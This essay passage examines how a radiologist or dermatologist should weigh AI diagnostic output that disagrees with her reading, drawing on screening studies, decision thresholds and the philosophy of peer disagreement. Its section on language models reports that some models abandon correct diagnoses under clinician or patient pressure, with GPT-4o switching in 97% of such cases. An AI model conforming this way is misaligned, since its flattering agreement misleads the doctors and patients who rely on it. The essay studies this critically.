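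Interval cancers are an imperfect stand-in for the cancer the radiologist may have misjudged, because many were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms from 119 such cases and found no sign of cancer in 68.9% of them. The mass in version A is clearly visible, so the software may do better on it than the Norwegian figures suggest.

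On the other hand, a high score for the whole examination may be due to something other than the mass. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers, the AI system marked the right place in 35% of cases and a wrong place in 24%. A mark elsewhere in the breast gives the radiologist a reason to look there, but not to change her mind about the mass.

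A German study shows the dependence from the other side. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had two radiologists and the Transpara software read the mammograms of 15,356 women independently. A consensus meeting then reviewed every examination that any of the three had flagged. The study's totals imply the following:

| Flagged by | Examinations | Cancers found | Share with cancer |
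|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist and the software | 362 | 92 | 25% |
| The software only | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |
| At least one radiologist only | 1,041 | 13 | 1.2% |

In both kinds of disagreement, about one case in eighty turned out to be cancer. Most of the women whom only the software flagged had a probability of cancer far below 1% before its result, since neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious. The 1.2% rate is therefore not necessarily the right answer for version A or B.

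The software's false alarms overlapped considerably with the radiologists'. Among women in whom the study found no cancer, the software flagged 21% of those whom a radiologist had also flagged, and 6% of the rest. For women whom a radiologist had flagged, a clearance from the software therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.16, which would lower the more worried radiologist's probability of cancer in version B to about 9%. The true ratio may be higher, making a clearance less reassuring, because the study counted women without further work-up as free of cancer.

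*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an older system on examinations from 2011 to 2013 that radiologists had already recalled. At the chosen cut-off, the system would have prevented about 30% of the false alarms and missed about 6% of the cancers, so an all-clear from it had a likelihood ratio near 0.2. That is far above the 0.03 needed to justify cancelling a biopsy when the doctor's initial probability of cancer is 40%.

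### Shared labels, shared blind spots and private information

Doctors' and AI systems' errors overlap partly because of how developers train the systems. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a case from outside cancer. Doctors often grade knee arthritis on X-rays with a scale developed in the 1960s on a White British population. The grade explains only a small part of the extra pain that poorer and Black patients in the United States report. Pierson and colleagues trained a model on patients' own pain scores, and it explained much more of that extra pain. If they had trained it on doctors' grades instead, its agreement with a doctor would have been very weak evidence that the doctor was right.

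Training on biopsy results doesn't fully remove the problem for cancer, since doctors mostly biopsy what looks suspicious. A cancer that nobody suspected can enter the training data as a healthy breast unless someone follows the patient long enough to correct the label. Transpara's training set included earlier false negatives as well as over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers, which should help. The detailed training data are proprietary, so a radiologist can't check how well they cover the cancers she tends to miss.

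A disagreement is more informative when the doctor and the software tend to miss different cancers, as they can. In the German study, the software flagged 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, a type that often distorts the tissue without forming a clear lump, while the average radiologist caught 7. Of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the software caught 8 and the average radiologist 10. These samples are small, but if the pattern holds, a flag on a subtle distortion deserves more weight than the software's published average would suggest, and a clearance of a dense, fast-growing mass deserves less.

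The doctor and the system may also each have information that the other lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) represents what the doctor and the system know as two sets of cues drawn from a common pool. Each side averages its own cues, and the overlap is the share of the system's cues that the doctor already has. If the system uses ten cues and she has six of them, the overlap is 0.6. At an overlap of 1, the system's output adds nothing to what she knows, however accurate the system is by itself.

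In their numerical example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and the doctor and the system each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms in 1% of healthy people. A single flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83.1% if it is based on independent evidence, but leaves it at 6.5% if it merely repeats the evidence behind the first. Amin and colleagues show that a doctor who counts shared evidence twice can make worse decisions with an informative system than without it. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists do neglect the dependence between their own evidence and the AI's, though they also give AI predictions too little weight.

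In this model, two parties with the same cues cannot disagree, so a disagreement means at least one of them has a cue the other lacks. If the software flagged an irregular edge that the close-up views explain as normal tissue lying across the mass, the flag should barely change the radiologist's estimate of the probability of cancer. If the software responded to a faint texture that she can't see, the flag is new evidence. The model leaves out real disagreements that arise because the two parties weigh the same cues differently.

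The starting probability must also be independent of the AI's output. If the radiologist saw the AI's flag before she settled on 1%, multiplying by the likelihood ratio counts the flag twice.

### Language models that receive the doctor's diagnosis first

Mammography software receives images, so the radiologist's opinion can't influence its score. A chatbot often receives the doctor's opinion as part of the question, so its answer depends partly on that opinion, and no published accuracy figure reflects this.

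*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers tested 21 configurations of eight language models, giving them either the case alone or the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps. They ran every case 20 times under each condition and instructed the models to do their own analysis and not mimic the clinician.

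The models' diagnoses still moved toward the clinician's. When the prompt included an expert's list, the share of runs in which the model and clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The models also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. When the researchers removed it from the clinician's list and substituted poor next steps, the models listed the correct diagnosis less often than they had on their own, by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning showed no meaningful change.

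In another experiment, closer to an open disagreement, a simulated clinician argued against the diagnosis a model had chosen. If the model had been wrong, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and if it had been right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis in 100% of the cases where it had been wrong and 97% of those where it had been right. A switch by GPT-4o therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 in favour of the clinician, which is practically no evidence. The GPT-5 configurations with reasoning enabled switched in about 27% of cases where they had been wrong and 6% or 7% where they had been right, a ratio of roughly 4. When they kept their diagnosis, the ratio was about 0.8, which is only slight evidence against the clinician.

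If a doctor tells the chatbot that she thinks a mass is benign and it agrees, she may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion when it partly repeats her own. Disagreement from a model that usually conforms to the user's view is stronger evidence than its agreement, because it occurs despite that tendency. Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians using highly conformist models ask for the model's diagnosis before entering their own. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident also recovered the correct diagnoses lost to poor input from the clinician in the three models on which they tried it.

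These simulations used short, polished arguments, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models still change their diagnoses under pressure from patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a patient's wrong but closely related diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%, although the patient had added no medical information.

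### Where the 2% threshold comes from

The action threshold depends on two harms. Let *H* be the harm of a biopsy to a woman who turns out not to have cancer, and *B* the benefit of finding a cancer now, which is what she loses if the doctor misses it. If the probability of cancer is *p*, a biopsy is worth doing when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The threshold is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal, *H* / (*H* + *B*). A threshold of 2% implies that *B* is 49 times *H*, so missing one cancer is as bad as 49 needless biopsies.

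According to *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* (Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz, 2012), the 2% figure originally came from studies of particular mammographic findings, not from a calculation of this kind. Those findings turned out to be cancer less than 2% of the time, so doctors could safely watch them. BI-RADS adopted the figure for its "probably benign" category, and doctors came to apply it to breast lesions in general. The radiologist Stamatia Destounis gave the same limit in a 2026 interview with Diagnostic Imaging while discussing the newest edition of BI-RADS.

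Burnside and colleagues tested the convention with a model in which a radiologist chooses each year between a biopsy and another annual mammogram. They measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, which give less weight to time lived in poor health. The model treated a biopsy as a loss of two weeks of healthy life for a 40-year-old, rising to four weeks at age 100. The best threshold for biopsy was 2% for women aged 42 to 75, 1% for younger women, and 3% to 5% for older women, who have fewer years to gain from early treatment. Age affected the result most, followed by the harm assigned to the biopsy.

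The patient in the breast case is 52, which puts her in the 2% group. Under the model's assumptions, the harm of a biopsy is equivalent to losing about 2.4 weeks of healthy life. By the simpler formula above, a 2% threshold then implies that finding her cancer now is worth about 118 weeks of healthy life. She may see this differently. If she dreads the needle or has had a bad experience with a biopsy, *H* is larger and her threshold is higher.

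The model leaves out two things that could also raise the threshold. The first is harm from treatment. Some cancers, particularly those still confined to the milk ducts, would never have troubled the patient, so treating them does only harm. Suppose *H* is 1 and *B* is 49 for a dangerous cancer, but one cancer in five is harmless and treating it does 20 units of harm. The average benefit drops to about 35 and the threshold rises to 2.8%. The second is the six-month follow-up that the radiologist planned in version A. With that follow-up, a biopsy now would bring the diagnosis forward by six months instead of a year, which makes it less valuable.

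### Which of these numbers a working doctor has

The threshold is the easiest input to get, since BI-RADS gives a default and the patient can say how she feels about a biopsy. The system's overall sensitivity and specificity should be in its documentation.

The starting probability of 1% is only a rough estimate, because a radiologist who writes "probably benign" is giving a range. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites large follow-up datasets in which cancer was found in 0.39% of such cases within two years. Starting from 0.39%, a flag needs a ratio above about 5 to justify a biopsy, compared with 2 when starting from 1%. Lunit's default setting, with a ratio of 4, would not be enough. The radiologist's own rate could be higher or lower than 0.39%. Destounis says that many radiologists who audit their cases are surprised by how often they use the category. If the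 audit also tracked outcomes, a radiologist could learn how many of her "probably benign" patients had cancer.

The radiologist almost never knows the likelihood ratio for the AI result among cases she has read the same way. Amin and colleagues note that combining the two opinions perfectly would require knowing when doctor and system tend to agree and which is more likely to be right when they don't, and that people rarely know this much detail. To estimate the ratio, a hospital would have to record each reading before the radiologist sees the AI output, then wait for outcomes. If 0.39% of "probably benign" masses are cancer, collecting 50 cancers would take nearly 13,000 such readings, which is realistic only for a large screening programme.

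She can still try a range of plausible ratios and see whether her decision changes. If the probability starts at 1%, ratios of 4, 10 and 18 all raise it past the threshold, so she doesn't need to know which is right. If it starts at 40%, clearances with ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 both leave it well above the threshold. If it starts at 0.39%, a ratio of 4 leaves it below the threshold and a ratio of 10 raises it above. In that case an ultrasound of the mass would help her more than a better guess at the ratio.

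## Whether the AI system is the doctor's equal, superior or instrument

A radiologist rarely knows how often the software is right when it contradicts her, so she has to rely on a more general view of how its judgment compares with her own. If she thinks it is about as good, she can turn to what philosophers have written about disagreement between equals. If she thinks it is better, she seems obliged to follow it. She might also treat its output as one more test result, without comparing its judgment with hers.

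### Disagreement between equals

An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as likely to be right on a question as oneself. In the standard example of peers disagreeing, two friends at a restaurant add a 20% tip to the bill, split it and round up to the nearest dollar, each doing the sum in their head. When they disagreed in the past, a calculator showed each of them right equally often, and tonight neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. The first friend gets $43 and the second gets $45. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, notes that even philosophers who usually defend keeping one's original view tend to accept that the first friend should now be much less confident of $43, and not significantly more confident of it than of $45.

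According to the equal weight view, which extends this verdict to peer disagreement in general, a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that rejecting this view has an absurd consequence. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an equally good colleague about 50 masses and assumes each time that the colleague probably made the mistake. She could then conclude that she is the better reader without having seen any biopsy results.

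On the steadfast view, a person can reasonably keep her belief when a peer disagrees. If she reasoned well from the evidence, the peer's mistake doesn't change what the evidence supports.

The two views disagree about what Christensen calls Independence, the principle that someone deciding how much another person's opinion should affect her belief must assess that opinion without relying on the reasoning behind her own initial belief. Under this principle, the radiologist in version A, who thinks the mass is benign, can't argue that the flag must be wrong because the mass is benign. She can still discount the flag for reasons that don't depend on how she read the mass. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* allows this when there is reason to think a peer is reasoning less well than usual. An untested scanner would give her similar reason to discount the software.

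Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes reasonable belief depend entirely on the distribution of opinion. In his example, which Christensen discusses, two peers study evidence that supports a probability of 20%. One arrives at 20%, while the other misjudges the evidence and arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though one of them judged the evidence correctly. Kelly prefers the Total Evidence View, on which a reasonable belief depends on the original evidence as well as on the disagreement. The peer who judged the evidence correctly may then move less.

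Christensen replies that the equal weight view describes the right response to only one piece of evidence, the disagreement. The peer at 80% still has the original evidence, which gives him a separate reason to lower his confidence further. So the view doesn't imply that both peers end up with equally rational beliefs.

Kelly is right that the two peers are in different positions, but a doctor can't easily use that difference. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, points out that a clinician who disagrees with a model can hardly know whether she was the one who reasoned correctly. Feeling sure that she was doesn't settle the question. Christensen imagines a trial of a drug that impairs people's algebra but leaves them feeling clear-headed. A volunteer who may have taken it should trust his algebra less than usual, however obvious his answers seem. A radiologist at the end of a night shift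 has a similar reason to be careful.

### An algorithm as confident as the dermatologist

Pozzi and colleagues describe a case from Grote and Berens's *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020) in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think the dermatologist can't easily know how much weight to give the algorithm when she can't tell how it produces its results. They still say that deferring to it "would seem like a reasonable choice", because its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts.

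Suppose the dermatologist puts the chance of melanoma at 20% and the algorithm puts it at 80%. She ends at 50% if she splits the difference and stays at 20% if she stands firm. Removing a suspicious mole is a minor operation and missing a melanoma can be fatal, so she should have the mole removed at either figure. The choice between the two views would matter more if the next step did more harm. Suppose a major operation were worth doing only when the chance of disease was above 60%, and the doctor put that chance at 80% and the system put it at 20%. She would operate if she stood firm, but not if she moved to 50%.

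Splitting the difference is a rough rule even for peers. Christensen describes someone who is 92% confident of a claim and learns that a peer is 91% confident. Splitting the difference would make her slightly less confident, but she ought to become more confident, because a second person has checked the evidence and reached nearly the same conclusion. He thinks she can do this and still give the peer's opinion equal weight.

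A system trained on doctors' labels, as noted earlier, only predicts what doctors would say, so Grote and Berens's reason for deferring to it is weaker than it looks. If the output were the considered view of five dermatologists, the doctor would be outnumbered, and on the equal weight view her own assessment would count for only a sixth of the total. Elga also notes that the weight of many peers depends on how independently they reached their conclusions. If all five learned to overlook the same rare form of melanoma, their opinions together count for little more than one.

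### Whether such different reasoners can be peers

A doctor and an AI system usually have different information and process it differently, unlike the friends in the restaurant, who have the same bill and do the same arithmetic. Pozzi and colleagues point out that some of the usual criteria for peerhood, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to software.

Mishra distinguishes two kinds of peerhood that people often confuse. Rationality peers are equally likely to respond rationally to the evidence, while accuracy peers are equally likely to form true beliefs. Judging how rationally an opaque system responds to an image is difficult, but a hospital can count how often the system is right. An AI system can therefore be a doctor's accuracy peer even if it makes no sense to call the system rational.

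The doctor and the AI system still have different information. Mishra suggests that the doctor first compare the system's output with the belief she would form from the same information, and then take everything else into account. In version A, the radiologist could do this by writing down her estimate after seeing the original mammogram and before seeing the close-up views. Once she has seen the close-ups, she will find it hard to reconstruct what she would have thought without them.

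It is also unclear how similar two accuracy records must be to count as equal. Mishra cites a comparison in which the best models had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 92.5%, and the best doctors had 86.4% and 90.5%. If doctors should split the difference with peers and defer to superiors, then how they should respond when they disagree with such a model depends on whether these small gaps make it their superior.

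Maya Krishnan, a philosopher whom Pozzi and colleagues cite, observes that the standard debates don't consider disagreement between reasoners as different as people and AI systems. Pozzi and colleagues argue that if a person and an AI system track different indicators, they are independent sources and can disagree without either having made a mistake. The friends' results can't both be correct answers to the same sum, so at least one friend made a mistake. But the radiologist in version A may have judged the edge of the mass correctly while the software responded to a faint texture elsewhere in it. The flag would then be evidence of cancer but little evidence that she had misread the image.

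*Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a prospective study of nail disorders, found a pattern that fits the idea that doctors and AI systems are complementary equals. It measured how far assessors agreed in their correct answers, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the main suspected diagnosis, dermatologists scored 0.51 with one another and AI systems scored 0.63 with one another. The score between the two groups was −0.08, with a plausible range from −0.58 to 0.43. Perhaps dermatologists and AI systems are good at different cases. But the score could also be low because one group was right much more often than the other, which would be no reason to treat them as complementary equals.

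### The argument for following a superior system

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, consider systems that are better than doctors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor who knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, more accurate and more reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and align her verdict with it.
2. In some areas of medicine, AI systems will eventually be sources of this kind.
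3. So doctors in those areas will have an obligation, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the systems' outputs.

Bjerring and Busch support the first premise with an analogy. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist in reading such scans. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in every way that the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, it takes over the specialist's role. Bjerring and Busch don't recommend this kind of medicine, and mainly argue that meeting the obligation would conflict with patient-centred care. This conflict is the problem behind the example that Holm borrows from them.

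The analogy fits some doctors better than others. The general practitioner has no firm view to give up, while the radiologist in version A has examined the mass and formed one. She may also have information that the system lacks.

Elga distinguishes deferring to a weather forecaster's information from deferring to her judgment in using it, though someone can do both. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. However good her judgment is, you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5%.

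Similarly, a radiologist with an older mammogram showing the same mass unchanged should ask what the system would return if it had processed that image too. If the software accepts older images, she can find out. Otherwise she has to estimate the answer, so the diagnosis again draws on her own knowledge of breast disease. Bjerring and Busch avoid this difficulty by assuming that future systems will have more of the relevant information than even expert doctors, but that assumption is false for a system without the older mammogram.

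### Whether the system's output should replace the doctor's reasons

On a stronger view of epistemic authority, called pre-emption, a doctor who meets a superior source should stop weighing her own evidence. Pozzi and colleagues quote the philosopher Arnon Keren, who holds that an authority's belief gives others a "preemptive reason" to disregard other relevant evidence they may have. Linda Zagzebski defends a similar idea, that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons rather than adding to them. If the software were an authority for the radiologist in version A, she would have to disregard the smooth edge of the mass once the flag appeared.

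The best argument for pre-emption is that mixing in a less reliable judgment can make the result worse. Mishra distinguishes a model that gets right everything the doctor gets right, and more, from one that is more accurate overall but sometimes wrong where she is right. Suppose a doctor judges 100 masses benign or malignant and is right about 80. The table gives invented results for one system of each sort:

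| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 85 | 90 |
| Only the system right | 5 | 18 |
| Only the doctor right | 0 | 8 |
| System right when they disagree | 5 of 5 | 18 of 26 |

Over the same set of cases, the difference between the AI system's and the doctor's numbers of correct diagnoses equals the number of cases that only the system gets right minus the number that only the doctor gets right. If the diagnosis is yes-or-no, a more accurate system must therefore be right in most of the cases where they disagree.

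If the doctor always follows System 2, she is right 90 times. If she overrides it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right about 85 times. Overriding improves her results only if she can pick out cases in which she is more likely than the system to be right, and it will make them worse if she does it because she usually trusts herself.

But on the same figures, a doctor who never overrode System 2 would get eight cases wrong that she had diagnosed correctly herself. If she could recognise six of these errors, and mistakenly overrode the system in only two other cases, she would be right 94 times. Mishra concludes that she should defer completely to a system like the first and only partly to one like the second, even though the second is more accurate. In practice, five disagreements would be far too few to show that a system was never wrong when the doctor was right.

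Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people unable to notice an authority's errors. Suppose the software clears a mammogram that shows a large, spiky mass because a fault has mixed up two patients' files. The image would make the radiologist suspect a problem, but pre-emption requires her to disregard what she sees. Elga similarly argues that if the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, nobody should believe her, whatever her record. He adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, since people should not be fully certain that they can identify good advisers.

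A defender of pre-emption can reply that the software is an authority only while it works properly, so signs of a fault remove its authority before the question arises of whether its output replaces the doctor's reasons. This reply works when a corrupted file produces an error message, but not when the only sign of a fault is that the output conflicts with the image. The defender could let the doctor use her own reasons only in extreme conflicts, but then she is still weighing her evidence against the output.

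Software errors can also be harder to detect than one doctor's. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a deployed model errs by "whole classes of patients" at once. If a program regularly missed one type of tumour and every radiologist who used it set her own reading aside, the hospital would have no record of disagreement to alert it to the problem. It might not find the pattern until the patients came back with larger tumours.

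In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine doubt that an AI system can be an expert or an authority. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack, though a doctor and a system she has properly made part of her practice may together form an expert. On Alvin Goldman's account, quoted in Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022), an expert must also be able to use accurate information to answer new questions in her field. Mammography software can score a new image, but it can't consider whether a mass might be a scar from an operation it has no record of. Chatbots can at least respond to that question, so Goldman's test excludes them less clearly.

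Bjerring and Busch could answer that a doctor should follow the more accurate source whether or not it counts as an expert. Ferrario and colleagues' doubts are a stronger objection to pre-emption. When a doctor defers to a human specialist, she can set aside her own reasons partly because she expects the specialist to have considered them already, but she can't assume that the software took the smooth edge into account.

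Pozzi and colleagues argue against treating either the clinician or the AI system as the authority. In their view, a system's output usually has to be balanced against other evidence about the patient, except when the output can stand alone, as with some systems that detect diabetic eye disease. Treating the clinician as the authority, however, discards what the system could contribute.

### Tacit knowledge and the patient's account

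Experienced doctors know things they can't fully put into words. A dermatologist may feel that a mole is wrong before she can name the feature that makes it look wrong. Bjerring and Busch allow that medicine may involve practical know-how that nobody can encode in an AI system. They suggest that this know-how might explain how a doctor "can be excused" from following a superior system. Pozzi and colleagues object to this wording because it treats the trained eye as a lesser source and puts the burden of proof on the doctor who overrides the system.

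Whether a doctor's hunch is good evidence depends on how often such hunches are right. A clinic could find out by recording and removing every lesion that the system cleared but that gave the dermatologist a bad feeling she couldn't explain. If 12 of 40 such lesions turned out to be melanoma, compared with 1 in 40 of the other lesions the system had cleared, her hunches would deserve great weight, but they would deserve none if the two rates were the same. Without such a record, there is little support for either obliging doctors to suppress a hunch or giving them a right to act on it.

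The patient's account may be evidence that the system never receives. Pozzi and colleagues point out that people describe illness in their own ways, and some of what they report won't fit the categories a system accepts. Funer describes a gap between statistical findings, which simplify, and the patient, who may be an outlier. He thinks doctors narrow this gap by using background knowledge to judge which findings apply.

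Suppose the woman in the breast case mentions that a seat belt badly bruised her at the place the software has flagged. An injury can damage fatty tissue in a way that looks like cancer on a mammogram, so her story gives the radiologist a harmless explanation based on information the software did not have. Her story could also mislead the radiologist, because people who find a lump tend to search their memories for a cause. The radiologist therefore has reason to investigate the injury, perhaps with an ultrasound, before settling on either diagnosis.

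Bjerring and Busch report some evidence that extra information matters. In a 2018 study of eye scans, a deep learning system made errors in 5.5% of referral decisions, while the two best retina specialists made errors in 6.7% and 6.8%. The gap between the system and clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians also had the history and notes they normally use. A reviewer suggested to them that junior doctors, who may have less information, might therefore have a stronger obligation than experienced ones to accept an output. If so, one doctor could be obliged to defer to an output when her colleague is not.

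### Whether AI systems are more accurate than doctors

The argument for deferring to an AI system depends on that system being more accurate than the particular doctor for the kind of patient she is treating. Early comparisons show how much the measured difference in accuracy depends on the method. Mishra summarises a 2019 review of medical imaging studies in which models had an average sensitivity of 88.6% and human practitioners had 79.4%. The models' lead fell to 6.3 percentage points when the review included only studies that tested both on the same images, and to 0.6 when it compared the best model with the best human result in each study. These models are old, but a new comparison can exaggerate the difference in the same ways.

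For skin lesions, whether the doctor or the AI system is more accurate depends on the doctor's experience. *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* (Smith, 2026) describes a comparison on cases from March 2023 to August 2025, with an emphasis on uncommon and difficult diagnoses. The best model, a version of PanDerm that uses a single type of input, named the right type of lesion in 72.2% of cases, compared with 68.2% for doctors with less than three years' experience. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* adds that experts with more than ten years' experience reached 74.2%, while the version of the model that combines several types of input reached 66.3%.

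On these averages, Bjerring and Busch's obligation would apply to the junior doctor but not to the senior one. However, the four-point difference between the junior doctors and the best model does not show how often the model was right when they disagreed. Per 100 lesions, the model alone might have been right in 5 and a junior doctor alone in 1, or the model alone in 20 and the doctor alone in 16. Only the first pattern would support nearly complete deference. The readers also worked from images and recorded data, so they could not touch a lesion or ask how it had changed. The set contained many difficult cases, so the percentages may not hold in an ordinary clinic.

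Mishra argues that developers should report how models and doctors performed when they disagreed, as well as the sensitivity and specificity of each. The German figures from Lehnen and colleagues given earlier allow this comparison for breast screening. Either the software or the radiologists, but not both, flagged 1,902 examinations, and the software was right about 1,038 of them, or 55%.

By that count, the software was about as accurate as a pair of radiologists. Nearly all of its advantage came from avoiding false alarms, and a count of right answers gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer. The radiologists found three more cancers. The study left out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. It also compared only first readings of screening mammograms, so it didn't include close-up views of masses that had already caused concern.

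Language models have shown much larger leads on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested a system built on OpenAI's o3 model on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or a doctor had to ask questions and order tests step by step before giving a diagnosis. The system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, while the doctors averaged 20%.

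This comparison left out much of ordinary practice. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them consult colleagues, search engines or other outside resources, as a generalist with a puzzling case normally would. The cases were also unusual enough that doctors had published them. Because the test included no healthy patients or minor complaints, it can't show how often a system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease. The result gives a generalist good reason to take a chatbot's suggestion seriously when she can't diagnose a case, but it gives a radiologist little reason to follow a chatbot on whether a common breast mass is malignant, which the study didn't test.

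### Treating the output as a test result

If neither equality nor superiority fits, a doctor can treat the AI system's output like a blood result, weighing it alongside everything else she knows. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* defends a version of this position. It argues that medical AI can supply accurate correlations, whereas medicine looks for causes that it can ground in observation. On this view, until medical practice can incorporate that difference, AI should be one of doctors' tools, subject to the authority of the practice.

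That argument is stronger for choosing a treatment than for diagnosing a mass. To decide whether to order a biopsy, the radiologist needs to know how probable cancer is, and she can learn this from a correlation even if nobody understands the cause. A simpler reason to treat the output as a test result is that she then needs neither a cut-off between peers and superiors nor a rule for discarding her own evidence, and she can give the system more weight on the tumours it detects well and less on those it tends to miss.

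Calling the output a test result, however, doesn't determine how much weight the doctor should give it. The label doesn't distinguish an instrument from a peer either, because she could treat a second radiologist's opinion as evidence in the same way. In Elga's formulation of the equal weight view, which *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes, a person's probability for a disputed claim should equal the conditional probability she would have given it before thinking it through, supposing that a disagreement like this one arose. To apply this, the doctor has to ask in advance how often she and the AI system would each be right if they disagreed in these circumstances.

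Diagnostic software also differs from a blood test in that it does a task the doctor does herself. A doctor doesn't try to measure sodium by looking at the patient, so an unexpected sodium result gives her little information about her own skill. The software classifies the same mammogram she has just read, so its disagreement can also give her reason to doubt her reading. She would overlook this if she treated the software's flag only as evidence about the breast.

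Mishra objects to updating on the system's output by Bayes' rule. Suppose three clinicians, whose sensitivity and specificity are 70%, 80% and 90% respectively, reach the same estimate for a patient and consult a system whose sensitivity and specificity are 75%. The rule uses the estimate and the system's reliability but not the clinician's own reliability, so all three end with the same probability. Mishra finds this hard to accept, since the system's output should surely trouble the best clinician, who is more reliable than the system, less than it troubles the worst, who is less reliable.

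Equal estimates would deserve equal treatment if each clinician had already allowed for her own error rate. The least reliable clinician would then rarely be justified in giving an estimate as extreme as the best clinician's, because her reading of the image would be weaker evidence. But doctors may not make this allowance. Suppose two radiologists each estimate a 1% chance that a mass is cancer. When the first gives this estimate, 0.5% of the masses turn out to be cancer, compared with 4% for the second. The AI system flags both masses, which multiplies the odds of cancer by 18, and both radiologists calculate a new probability of 15%. The figure should be about 8% for the first radiologist's patient and about 43% for the second's. The outcome audit suggested earlier would show a radiologist whether her estimates tend to be too high or too low.

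## What the AI system's reasons add

Unlike a blood result, a colleague who disagrees can give her reasons. Suppose the radiologist in version A, who thinks the breast mass is benign, shows the mammogram to a colleague who suspects cancer. The colleague might point to a short spiky stretch of edge that the radiologist overlooked. She might notice that the close-up views are blurred, which would give the radiologist less reason to think the edge is smooth. Or she might say she is worried because the mass is new, which would reveal that she hasn't seen an older mammogram that shows it.

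*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes the reconciliation problem, which Maya Krishnan identified. The worry is that clinicians who can't understand how a system reached its output can't rationally resolve a disagreement with it. That claim is too strong, because the system's record in past disagreements could settle the matter without any reasons. But doctors rarely have that record, so reasons would be valuable if the system could supply them.

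### What each type of explanation reports

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected the score. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates how much the score depends on activity in a late layer of the network, then colours the corresponding regions of the image. The colours come from the network's own numbers, but they only show location. If the lower edge of the mass is red, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the software responded to the edge's shape, its brightness or a speck of dust on the detector. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a test in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

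Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to the result. Suppose a system predicts an average cancer risk of 10% across its patients and 25% for this woman. A method called SHAP divides the 15-point difference among her features, perhaps 13 points for the irregular edge, 4 for her age and minus 2 for having no family history. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and picks out the features with the most influence. Either method would help the radiologist see how much each fact influenced the system's prediction, but not whether it should have had that much influence.

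Developers can also edit an explanation before a doctor sees it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) built explanations for diagnoses of blackouts, which may be epileptic seizures, faints or psychogenic seizures. Each explanation gave the two most influential features in the form "because the patient has this and that, the diagnosis is most likely X". If medical experts had not listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that was on the list. The explanations therefore always sounded medically sensible, and a doctor reading them could never discover that the model had relied on something irrelevant, which would be the strongest reason to override it.

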